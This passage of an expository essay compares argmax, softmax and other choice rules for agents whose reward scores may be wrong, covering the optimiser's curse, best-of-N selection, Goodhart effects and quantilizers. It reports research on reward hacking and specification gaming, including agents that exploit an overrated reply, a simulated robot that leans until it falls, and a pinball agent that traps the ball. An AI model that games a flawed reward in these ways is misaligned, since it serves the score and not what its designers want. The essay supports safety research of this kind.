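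The model gives Raiffa's view a weight, δ, between 0 and 1. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls is between 0.3 and 0.7 and judges a bet by its lowest chance of winning. A bet on either colour is worth 0.3. The toss is worth 0.5 on Raiffa's view and 0.3 on the other, so at δ = 0.5 it is worth 0.4. This person would still give up as much as 0.1 of the prize to use the urn with known contents. But Ellsberg's questions fix the colour when they compare the two urns, so the person can't hedge and would give up as much as 0.2.

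The same weighting can be applied to the three replies. On Raiffa's view, a policy is worth its average score plus (H − log n)/β. On the other view, each reply is worth its score minus log(n)/β, and a policy is worth the average of these. Weighting the first by δ and the second by 1 − δ gives

average score + (δ × H − log n)/β,

and the policy that maximises this is softmax with an inverse temperature of β/δ. An agent that fully accepts Raiffa's view at β = 1 sends A about 67% of the time. At δ = 0.5, it should sample as if β were 2, which means sending A 87% of the time, B 12% and C 2%. At δ = 0, it should follow argmax. How much an agent should sample therefore depends on how far it thinks the draw protects it, as well as on the errors it expects.

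Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain how a draw might give partial protection. In their model, nature settles part of the uncertainty before the person acts and the rest afterwards. Suppose someone has already filled the urn in one of two ways. The share of red is between 0.3 and 0.5 in the first and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the second, but nature fixes the exact share only after the toss. In the first case, the worst chance of winning is 0.3 for a bet on red and 0.5 for a bet on black, so the toss is worth the average, 0.4. It is also worth 0.4 in the second case. That is better than the 0.3 for either bet alone but less than the 0.5 that Raiffa claimed for the toss.

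An agent with a faulty reward model is usually in the situation Raiffa had in mind, since drawing B, for example, doesn't change what the recipient of a message wants. The chances Raiffa would calculate are therefore correct for each possible reward function. The remaining disagreement is about whether the agent should judge the policy before the draw or the reply after it.

The hedge also requires the agent to act on whatever it draws. Saito notes that someone who slightly prefers red may be unable to go through with a bet on black when the coin selects it. Zollman's objection about regret applies here too, since an agent that draws C would want to draw again. An agent whose later preferences always agree with its earlier plans wouldn't have this problem, but Saito cites a result by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey that such an agent has no preference for randomising, so it wouldn't want the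 hedge.

People also differ in their attitudes to the coin toss. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, discusses an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler that compared randomising before the uncertainty is settled with randomising afterwards. Among participants who liked randomising afterwards, some liked randomising beforehand, some were indifferent to it and some were averse to it. Participants who were indifferent to randomising afterwards were nearly always indifferent to randomising beforehand.

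Many experiments accidentally let participants hedge by asking several questions and then paying for one at random. If someone bets on red in one question and black in another, the random payment is in effect Raiffa's coin toss. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found in *Randomize at your own Risk* that about half of their ambiguity-averse participants treated the whole set of questions as a single problem, which lets the random payment act as a hedge, while the other half treated each question separately.

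Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that participants didn't fully understand the problem. When the researchers explained it more fully, participants moved towards the choices that theories of ambiguity aversion predict. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as a sign that people find such behaviour reasonable on reflection. The finding makes it harder for a defender of Raiffa to put the resistance to his argument down to confusion, though it doesn't prove that the behaviour is rational.

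### One decision and many

Spreading has a clearer benefit when an agent makes many decisions and the rewards add up. In the earlier example of two actions with 60:40 beliefs, suppose the agent acts 100 times without feedback. The table shows each of four policies' average total reward and standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically differs from that average.

| Policy | Average total | Standard deviation if the same action is better every time | Standard deviation if the better action varies independently |
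|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 60 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Draw 60:40 each time | 52 | 11 | 5.0 |
| Draw evenly each time | 50 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Alternate between the actions | 50 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the third column, the agent is either right about the first action in all hundred decisions or wrong in all of them. Argmax then gets 100 or, with a 40% chance, nothing, while an even draw almost always gets between 40 and 60. An agent that uses one reward model for every message may well make shared errors like this, because a flaw in the model can affect every message that triggers it.

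In the last column, the errors are independent and largely cancel out regardless of what the agent does. Spreading then lowers the average result by up to 10 points without reducing the variation. It doesn't reduce the variation for a single decision either, since the result is 0 or 1 under every policy.

With shared errors, even an agent that maximises expected utility may want to spread its choices. Suppose a service has to shut down unless at least 30 of its 100 messages are good. Always taking the first action keeps it open with probability 0.6, whereas an even draw almost certainly does. The agent doesn't need a worst-case standard to prefer the even draw, because its utility depends on the total number of good messages and not just on each message separately. But alternating between the two actions gives exactly 50 good messages without any randomness.

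An agent that makes repeated attempts at one unknown task has another reason to spread its choices across the options. In an earlier paper, Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always opens the same jar may never find it. They compare this with a doctor who tries one treatment after another until the patient recovers. If the agent uses the same probabilities on every attempt, the policy that needs the fewest attempts on average picks each option in proportion to the square root of its probability of being right.

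With 60:40 beliefs, this means opening the likelier jar about 55% of the time, and the agent needs 1.98 attempts on average. Drawing 60:40 takes 2 attempts, the same as drawing evenly. With 90:10 beliefs, the best policy opens the likelier jar 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts, while matching the beliefs still takes 2. This is a case for graded sampling. The agent can calculate the probabilities from its beliefs, but they aren't proportional to those beliefs.

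However, it depends on the agent forgetting which jars it has opened. An agent that remembers can open the likelier jar first and then the other, which takes 1.4 attempts on average with 60:40 beliefs and 1.1 with 90:10. Similarly, a doctor who remembers which treatments have failed would do better to work down a list than to pick a treatment at random on each visit.

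## When the highest score is a mistake

An action can get an agent's highest score because it is good or because the agent has overrated it. The highest score is therefore more likely than the others to be too high. This favours sampling over argmax only if the errors lead argmax to a worse action than sampling would.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an agent scores three options that are all truly worth 0, and each score is off by a random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single score is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An agent that picks the top option and trusts its score therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, reaching 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

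The agent in this example loses nothing. If ten actions are all worth 0, then argmax, softmax and an even draw all yield 0. An even draw only avoids the disappointment, since the action it picks is as likely to be underrated as overrated.

When the options differ in value, choosing the option with the highest noisy score does better than sampling based on the same scores. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, again with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

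| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance that argmax picks the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, argmax picks the best option 73% of the time. Softmax at β = 1 picks it only about 60% of the time, because it in effect adds Gumbel noise that is larger than the error already in the scores.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much of a high score is real. Let h² be the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the options. On average, the top-scoring option's true advantage over the rest of the list is h² times its apparent advantage, and the remainder is error. Suppose ten replies differ in true value with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring errors have the same spread, so h² is one half. On average,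 the top-scoring reply then appears to be 2.18 better than the average reply but is really 1.09 better. Choosing it still gains 1.09 over picking a reply uniformly at random, while softmax at β = 1 would gain only about 0.7.

The curse does more damage when the agent uses a noisy score to decide whether to act at all. The same paper considers a change that makes a system worse by 1, measured by a test whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the test overstates its value by 1.53 on average. A developer who adopts every change that tests well will therefore adopt some harmful ones. Sampling makes this worse too. A developer who decided whether to adopt this change by applying softmax with β = 1 to the test result would adopt it about 30% of the time.

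### One bad score among a hundred

Argmax does badly when a single score is much too high. Suppose an agent has 100 possible replies. It correctly scores 99 of them at 3, but a fault in its reward model makes it score the last one at 10 when that reply is worth −50. The table shows how each rule does in this case, and how it would do if that reply were really worth 10.

| Rule | Chance of taking the reply scored 10 | Average value if it is worth −50 | Average value if it is worth 10 |
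|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | −50.0 | 10.0 |
| Softmax at β = 1 | 92% | −45.6 | 9.4 |
| Luce's rule on the scores | 3% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Even draw | 1% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Reject implausible scores, then argmax | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Softmax gives little protection because the faulty reply's weight grows exponentially with the error. That reply has a weight of about 22,000, while the other 99 have a combined weight of about 2,000. Lowering β helps only by making the agent less sensitive to all its scores. At β = 0.1, the agent picks the faulty reply 2% of the time, but it would pick an excellent reply that deserved its score of 10 just as rarely.

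Luce's rule does much better here, but mostly because it chooses almost evenly among the replies. Its protection also depends on where zero is on the scale. If the agent subtracts 2.9 from every score, each ordinary reply has a weight of 0.1 and the faulty one has a weight of 7.1, so the agent chooses the faulty reply 42% of the time.

The rule in the last row is deterministic. An agent that knows good replies almost never score above 5 can reject the reply that scored 10 and pick any of the others. It gets 3 whether or not the 10 is genuine, which is the highest worst-case result in the table.

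If the high-scoring reply really is worth 10, the agent gives up 7 points by rejecting it. Let q be the probability that the score is a fault. The reply's expected value is then 10 − 60q, which is above 3 if q is below about 12%. The agent should always take the reply when q is below that threshold and never when q is above it. By the averaging argument, a random draw never has a higher expected value than the better option. The agent therefore needs to estimate q, and softmax doesn't help with that.

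### Where a higher score stops meaning a better action

The two cases differ in how true value varies with the score. Let m(s) be the average true value of actions with score s. If m rises all the way to the highest score on the menu, the top action has the highest expected value, even if its score is inflated. If m is flat, as with the ten equal actions, the action argmax chooses is worth less than its score, but choosing it loses nothing. Argmax does harm only if m is higher at some lower score on the menu than at the top score. In the example with 100 replies, m is 3 at a score of 3 and −50 at a score of 10.

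Even when m falls, an agent that knows m doesn't need to sample. It should take the action whose score has the highest m.

Softmax has a corresponding condition on β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that as β increases, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value, measured over the actions the policy takes. The covariance is positive when higher-scoring actions tend to be better. If it starts positive and turns negative as β rises, the best β is where it crosses zero. In the example with 100 replies, the covariance is already negative at β = 0, where every reply is equally likely, so any positive β does worse than ignoring the scores.

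Whether m rises or falls depends partly on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models each score as the true value plus an error. If values and errors are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread and an average of zero, the true value is on average half the score. An action that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. The agent should therefore expect a high-scoring action to be worth less than its score, but a higher score still means a higher expected value.

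The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A very high score then almost always results from an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of actions above a score threshold approaches the average for all actions as the threshold rises. An agent that selects the very highest scores then does no better than if it drew evenly from all actions, although selecting moderately high scores could have helped.

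To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But earlier research had found that small reward models lead to worse results when developers optimise hard against them. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of true value.

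In one of their examples, this happens because the size of the errors depends on an action's true value. The errors average zero at every level of true value, but they are large for ordinary actions and absent for exceptional ones. Nearly every very high score therefore belongs to an ordinary action with a large positive error.

Good overall accuracy doesn't prevent this mistake either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model for choosing a treatment that is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data. The treatment it rates highest lies where the data are sparse, and none of the predicted benefit is real.

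### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers of language models run into this problem with best-of-N selection. The model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system sends the answer with the highest score. This is argmax over N random answers, so a larger N makes it more likely that the set includes a good answer, but also that it includes a bad one the reward model overrates.

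In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the reward model's quality by its average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. They prove that the loss from best-of-N can grow roughly in proportion to ε × √N, where ε is the square root of that average. This is because a large error on a rare answer may add little to the average. An error that affects one answer in N can be as large as ε × √N without raising the average squared error above ε². In the example with 100 replies, a single error of 60 gives an ε of only 6, and 6 × √100 is 60.

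They tested best-of-N with about 8,000 answers per question, all written by the small language model Phi-3-Mini, on three tests: school mathematics, harder mathematics, and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general exam. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to taking a single answer from Phi-3-Mini. With the largest, it raised accuracy by 13.1%. Best-of-N beat a single answer in ten of the twelve combinations of test and reward model, and both exceptions involved the smallest reward model.

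Huang and colleagues' remedy is to sample answers, weighting each by its original probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. Answers below the threshold get no weight. The rule comes from using a chi-squared penalty to limit departures from the original model. This penalty is heavier than the KL penalty for large increases in an answer's probability. Above the threshold, the weight rises linearly with the score, which makes the rule closer to Luce's rule than to softmax.

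Suppose the original model is equally likely to give each of the 100 replies, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The threshold is then 2.07. Each ordinary reply has an excess of 0.93 and the faulty one has an excess of 7.93, so the agent chooses the faulty reply 8% of the time. With a KL penalty of the same weight, which gives softmax at β = 1, it chooses the faulty reply 92% of the time. The average value is −1.2 with the first penalty and −45.6 with the KL penalty, both worse than an even draw.

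This rule has the strongest theoretical support of any sampling rule for faulty scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen penalty, it has the best possible guarantee when the developer knows only the average squared error of the scores. They also report that the version with exponential weights can fail to reach this guarantee whatever value of β the developer chooses. But the result concerns the worst case and assumes that the developer doesn't know where the errors are.

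The gains in the experiments were modest. On school mathematics with the smallest reward model, the sampler raised accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest reward model, the sampler did slightly worse than best-of-N, 12.4% against 13.1%. Many of the differences across the twelve combinations were not statistically significant.

Softmax with a tuned β can also help. Khalaf and colleagues collected 60,000 responses from a language model to a single prompt. They made the score equal to the true reward for most responses but reversed the relationship in the top 5%. When choosing from about 50 or more responses, softmax with the best β yielded about 10% more true reward than argmax. One would expect a difference at roughly this size, because a set of 50 includes at least one response from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

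In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, softmax with a tuned β reached the same peak without the decline. When the small model's scores were always misleading, the best β was zero. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that softmax reduces the harm from over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

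These results support a tuned softmax over argmax on a large menu, but Khalaf and colleagues could also avoid the decline by choosing N well and sending the highest-scoring answer, which is argmax on a smaller menu. Tuning either method requires a sample of true rewards. With enough of them, a developer could instead estimate m directly and select the answer with the highest estimated true value. Tuning one number takes less data than estimating a whole curve, so softmax may still be useful when true rewards are hard to obtain.

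### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is to correct the scores before choosing. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be. It combines the prior with each score by Bayes' rule, which pulls the score towards the prior average, and more strongly if the score is less reliable. The agent then takes the option with the highest corrected score. If the prior and error estimates are right, the agent is no longer disappointed on average.

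When all the scores are equally reliable and share a prior, this shrinking doesn't change their order, so an argmax agent makes the same choice with more realistic expectations. But shrinking also narrows the gaps between scores, so unless a softmax agent raised β to compensate, it would choose worse actions more often even though its estimates had improved.

Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. A commenter on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are between 36 and 60 because each is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Argmax on the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins. Softmax at β = 1 picks that box 98% of the time and the box with 50 coins less than once in 20,000 tries.

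Suppose the agent's prior is that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice errors have a standard deviation of about 8.2, so the agent should keep only about 27% of a noisy label's distance from 45. Its estimate for the box labeled 60 is then 49.1 coins, and it correctly takes the exact box. But if its prior had a standard deviation of 6, the estimate would be 50.3 and the agent would still choose the wrong box.

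This sensitivity is a weakness of the method. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) warn that Bayesian estimates depend on the choice of prior, arguably more so when the estimates were selected for being the highest. Their version adjusts shrinkage separately for each experiment. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

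Another correction subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and then applies argmax. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this for best-of-N selection in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network on a language model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well for answers like these and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of how uncertain the reward model's score is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each score.

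In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first out of 1,000 answers, but it fell to 996th after the penalty. For another problem, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. They trained the network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on three tests when the system chose from 512 answers.

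| Test | Highest score | Highest score after the penalty | Lowest penalty, ignoring the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every test, but the last column shows that the system did best on the two harder tests when it ignored the reward model's scores and chose the most typical answer. On GSM8K, the scores added less than a percentage point. Choosing typical answers works well when most unusual answers are wrong, but it also penalizes unusual answers that are right. The long solution in the example had also ignored the required format, which probably made it easier to detect.

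Yu and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues' sampler as too cautious, because it limits departures from the original model whether or not an answer is suspect. (Block is an author of both papers.) They point out that the sampler seldom did better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Penalising each answer separately can instead rule out suspicious high scores while keeping plausible ones. This advantage depends on a measure of uncertainty that identifies the bad scores. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representations with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never rose above 75%.

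A developer can also train several reward models and average their scores, which reduces errors that differ from one model to another. With five models and independent errors, the standard deviation of the average error is less than half that of a single model. Khalaf and colleagues list this method among several that researchers have tried with varying success.

Averaging the models' scores may not remove a large fault. Suppose one of five models gives the bad reply a score of 10, the other four give it 2, and all five give the ordinary replies 3. The bad reply's average is 3.6, so argmax still picks it. Its median is 2, so an agent that uses medians avoids it. If all five models share the fault and score the bad reply at 10, neither the average nor the median reveals the fault, and softmax at β = 1 would still send that reply 92% of the time.

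## Sampling only among acceptable actions

Softmax gives every action some probability, so an agent that uses it for long enough will eventually send reply C, the one it rates worst. It can prevent this by ruling out unacceptable replies and sampling among the rest. The effect depends on how the agent decides what to rule out.

### Excluding replies and then drawing

Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* studies two-stage rules. The agent narrows the menu to a subset, then applies Luce's rule to it and gives every other option zero probability. For the three replies, the agent might keep any that score at least 1, or any within one point of the best. Either way, it keeps A and B and drops C.

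Sparsemax drops low-scoring actions without a separate step. The agent multiplies each score by β, subtracts the same amount from every result and replaces negative numbers with zero. It picks the amount that makes the final numbers add up to 1, then uses them as probabilities. At β = 0.5, the three replies start at 1, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, so the agent never sends C. (At β = 1 it would always send A.)

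The last column of the table shows how adding reply D, which has a score of 3, affects the odds of A over B.

| Rule | Chances of A, B, C | Odds of A over B once D joins |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax at β = 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 2.7 to 1, as before |
| Keep scores of at least 1, then softmax at β = 1 | 73%, 27%, 0% | 2.7 to 1, as before |
| Keep replies within 1 point of the best, then softmax at β = 1 | 73%, 27%, 0% | B has no chance |
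| Sparsemax at β = 0.5 | 75%, 25%, 0% | B has no chance |

With a fixed floor, the odds between any two acceptable replies are the same in every menu that contains both, so the agent satisfies IIA among acceptable replies. It needs a fallback for menus where no reply reaches the floor. A floor that moves with the best reply violates IIA, because adding D raises the floor above B even though neither A nor B has changed.

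Sparsemax departs further from IIA, since adding or removing a third option can change the odds between two others even when sparsemax excludes nothing. At β = 0.25, the odds of A over B are 1.75 to 1 with C on the menu and 1.67 to 1 without it. Pitis therefore describes sparsemax and its relatives as "qualitatively different choice rules" rather than minor departures from IIA.

The choice axiom, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use it, rules out an agent that samples when the gap between options is small but chooses with certainty when it is large. Horan points out that Luce's own version was more lenient. If an option is never chosen over some rival on the menu, Luce's version requires only that removing that option leave the other probabilities unchanged. Dropping replies more than a point below the best meets that requirement. For a finite set of options, Horan proves that Luce's version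 and a transitivity condition together hold exactly when the agent excludes only options that fall far enough below another on the same scale that sets its sampling probabilities.

An agent may also exclude options for reasons unrelated to whether they are acceptable. Horan suggests that someone who must spend effort on each option they consider would ignore those unlikely to turn out best.

### The quantilizer

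A floor on scores does not protect against an overrated action. In the example with 100 replies, the faulty one scores 10 and passes any floor that the others pass. A quantilizer instead limits how much more often the agent can take any action than a trusted source would.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the proposal, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a human would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. Suppose a human would send A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. With q = 0.1, A and B each make up half of the top tenth, so the agent sends each 50% of the time. With q = 0.5, it sends A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%.

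*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. Starting with the highest-scoring action and moving down the ranking, the agent gives each action probability D(a)/q until the total would exceed 1. The action that would push the total above 1 gets the remaining probability, and the actions below it get none. At q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action with nonzero base probability.

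The limit on harm follows from this rule. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes that action.

1. No action gets more than its base probability divided by q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × h(a)/q.
3. The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm. The right side is the base distribution's expected harm divided by q.

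The agent doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, because the proof holds for every harm function. Conversely, a policy that gave some action a more probability than D(a)/q would exceed the limit if a were the only harmful action. A quantilizer does the best an agent can within the limit by giving its highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

Suppose the base distribution is an even draw from the 100 replies, and harm is the amount by which a reply's score overstates its value. The faulty reply then has a harm of 60 and the others have none, so the base's expected harm is 0.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the faulty reply 10% of the time, so its expected harm is 6, which is exactly the limit. Its average value is −2.3, compared with −50 for argmax. The even draw does better, averaging 2.5, because the faulty reply is the only one that scores above the rest.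 If that reply were worth 10, the quantilizer would average 3.7 and the even draw 3.1.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. Someone who picks at random will probably be fine, even if they can't vouch for any particular apple. Randomness is essential here, whereas a fixed rotation or a better plan could replace it in many of the earlier examples. An agent that always takes the same action respects the cap only if that action's base probability is at least q. Carey notes that when the actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so the harm from any deterministic choice has no limit.

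The quantilizer still gives little support to sampling in proportion to preference. The scores determine which actions are kept, but the probabilities of those actions follow the base distribution, except for the action at the boundary. With q = 0.5 in the human example, C remains the most likely reply although it has the lowest score. The guarantee also matters most when the agent can't estimate the chance of a fault.

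### Other ways to stay close to a trusted model

Developers more often use a KL penalty to keep a system close to a trusted model, but this limits individual actions less tightly. A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most log 10, or about 2.3. A policy limited only by that divergence could send the faulty reply 64% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) also explains why policies with high scores and low true reward can arise even at a moderate KL divergence.

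Best-of-N selection has a cap like the quantilizer's. The system can send an answer only if it is among the N draws, so the answer's probability is at most N times its base probability. The system sends the faulty reply 9.6% of the time with N = 10 and 63% of the time with N = 100. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether the method finds a rare fault depends on the fault's base probability and the number of draws. The cap also holds for what Khalaf and colleagues call soft best-of-n, which applies softmax to the N draws.

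This also suggests a way to approximate a quantilizer that takes little compute when the base is a language model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes sampling from a generative model conditioned to produce only outputs of the desired kind. If the system does this by drawing answers until one lands in the top fraction q, it needs 1/q draws on average. This is practical when q is 0.1, which takes about ten draws, but usually not when q is one in a million, which takes about a million.

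### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If humans take an action with a harm of a million once in a thousand times, the base's expected harm is already 1,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer may raise it to 10,000. The agent also usually has only a learned approximation of the base. If humans would take a disastrous action once in a million times, but the approximation assigns it a probability of one in a thousand, an agent with q = 0.001 could take it every time.

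Quantilizing has another weakness, according to MIRI, when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose nine in ten of them do 1 point of good and the rest do 9 points of harm, none of which is included in the scores. These effects cancel on average, so the base looks safe. But if the harmful tenth have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from them and does 9 points of unmeasured harm each time. Carey proves more generally that the guarantee weakens as the possible unmeasured good grows, and disappears if that good has no limit. If the scores can understate an action's value by any amount but overstate it only by a fixed amount, either copying the base or maximising the score gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

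Harm accumulates with repeated use. Over 100 messages with the faulty reply on every menu, the quantilizer's expected harm is 600, compared with 60 for the base, and it almost certainly sends the faulty reply at least once. The problem is worse when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose an agent writes ten words, choosing each from two that are equally likely under the base. With q = 0.5, it picks the higher-scoring word every time. This at most doubles the probability of any one word, but the agent is now certain to write a text that had a 1 in 1,024 chance under the base.

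The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole texts, which gives each one at most a 1 in 512 chance of being chosen. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* similarly extends the method to sequences of decisions by choosing a policy for the whole sequence. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly, and those in the top fraction become harder to find.

The proof does not determine q. Lowering q gives the scores more influence but reduces protection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that draws from options above a reward threshold, but leaves open when the agent could set that threshold itself as it gains experience.

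Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differed from the designer's real aim. In one, a jumping robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. Another task involved a car between two hills, and the third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball could raise the score. Each quantilizer learned from the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

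The quantilizers did better than the maximising agents on all three tasks, but copying all the demonstrations also avoided most of the trouble. Quantilizing did substantially better than copying only on the jumping task, with q = 0.01, and it did somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee covered only the pinball game, so the results don't follow the theory closely.

### Cut-offs in language-model decoding

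Language models make this kind of choice for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token (argmax). Plain sampling draws from the full distribution, but most practical rules remove some tokens before drawing.

Suppose a model continues "The sky was" with "blue" 50% of the time, "grey" 25%, "clear" 15%, "dark" 6%, and thousands of other words a total of 4%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words. With k = 2, it picks "blue" 67% of the time and "grey" 33%. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three words and picks them 56%, 28% and 17% of the time. Min-p sampling keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the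 most likely word's probability. With a fraction of 0.2, it keeps the same three words.

These rules differ more when the model has many reasonable options. After "Her name was", a thousand names might each have a probability of 0.1%. A top-k rule with k = 2 would keep two arbitrary names, top-p would keep 900, and min-p would keep all of them.

Min-p is a two-stage Luce rule that excludes any word whose weight is below a set fraction of the largest weight. Top-p is a quantilizer that uses the model's own probabilities as both the base and the scores, except that it keeps the whole of the word at the boundary. It can therefore raise a word's probability by a factor of at most 1/p. At p = 0.9, this limit is about 1.11 per word, but it compounds to about 38,000 over a 100-word text.

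Unlikely words are worth removing because their small probabilities add up over a text. If their combined probability is 4% at every position, a sample of 100 words drawn without removing them contains about four on average, and 98% of such samples contain at least one. A single absurd word can spoil a text, partly because the model then has to continue from it.

The case for sampling is stronger in open-ended writing than for the three replies. A word's probability measures how likely it is to come next, not how good it is, so a less likely word isn't necessarily worse. Greedy decoding also tends to get stuck in repetition in long texts, and it gives the same story to everyone who makes the same request. A developer who wants variety can sample, with a cut-off to keep out nonsense.

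When a task has only one right answer, as a sum does, variety has no value in itself. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and greedy decoding finds it, greedy decoding is always right and sampling is wrong 40% of the time. But greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step, which may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts its solution with "First" 40% of the time and with each of two other words 30% of the time. It is right 30% of the time after "First" and 90% of the time after either of the others, so a sampled solution is right 66% of the time. Greedy decoding starts with "First" and gets the answer wrong if it continues as most of those solutions do.

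The developer can draw several solutions and take the most common answer. With five draws and only one possible wrong answer, this method is right 78% of the time, and more draws raise that figure. Sampling helps identify the most likely answer, which argmax then selects.

### Near-ties and the return of the sharp line

A cautious agent might sample only among actions that score almost as well as the best one. If the cutoff is 0.1 points, the agent never loses more than 0.1 points on any draw, whereas softmax limits only the average loss. Someone who values variety can get it this way while giving up little in score.

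Ok and Tserenjigmid show that when an agent follows a threshold rule of this kind, you can't tell from its choices whether it is undecided between close options or knows its favourite and is experimenting. Under such a rule, option A can be nearly equal to B, and B to C, without A being nearly equal to C. Horan connects this to the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand, in which a series of negligible differences separates a heap from something that is plainly not a heap.

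The agent can lose a lot through such a chain. Suppose it holds a reply worth 2 points and gets a series of offers, each 0.1 points worse than what it currently holds. It treats each offer as a near-tie and flips a fair coin to decide whether to accept. After 40 offers it has lost 2 points on average, although it never lost more than 0.1 in a single step. It can prevent this by comparing each offer with the best reply it has held so far, but it then has to remember that reply.

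The threshold also brings back the sharp cutoff that sampling was supposed to remove. For example, an agent might keep only replies within one point of the best and then apply softmax at β = 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1.01, the agent sends B 27% of the time, but if B scores 0.99, the agent never sends it. In one respect this jump is worse than the one under argmax, which happens only at a tie and so doesn't change the shortfall. At the threshold, B is a full point worse than A, so the shortfall drops from 0.27 to zero when B is excluded.

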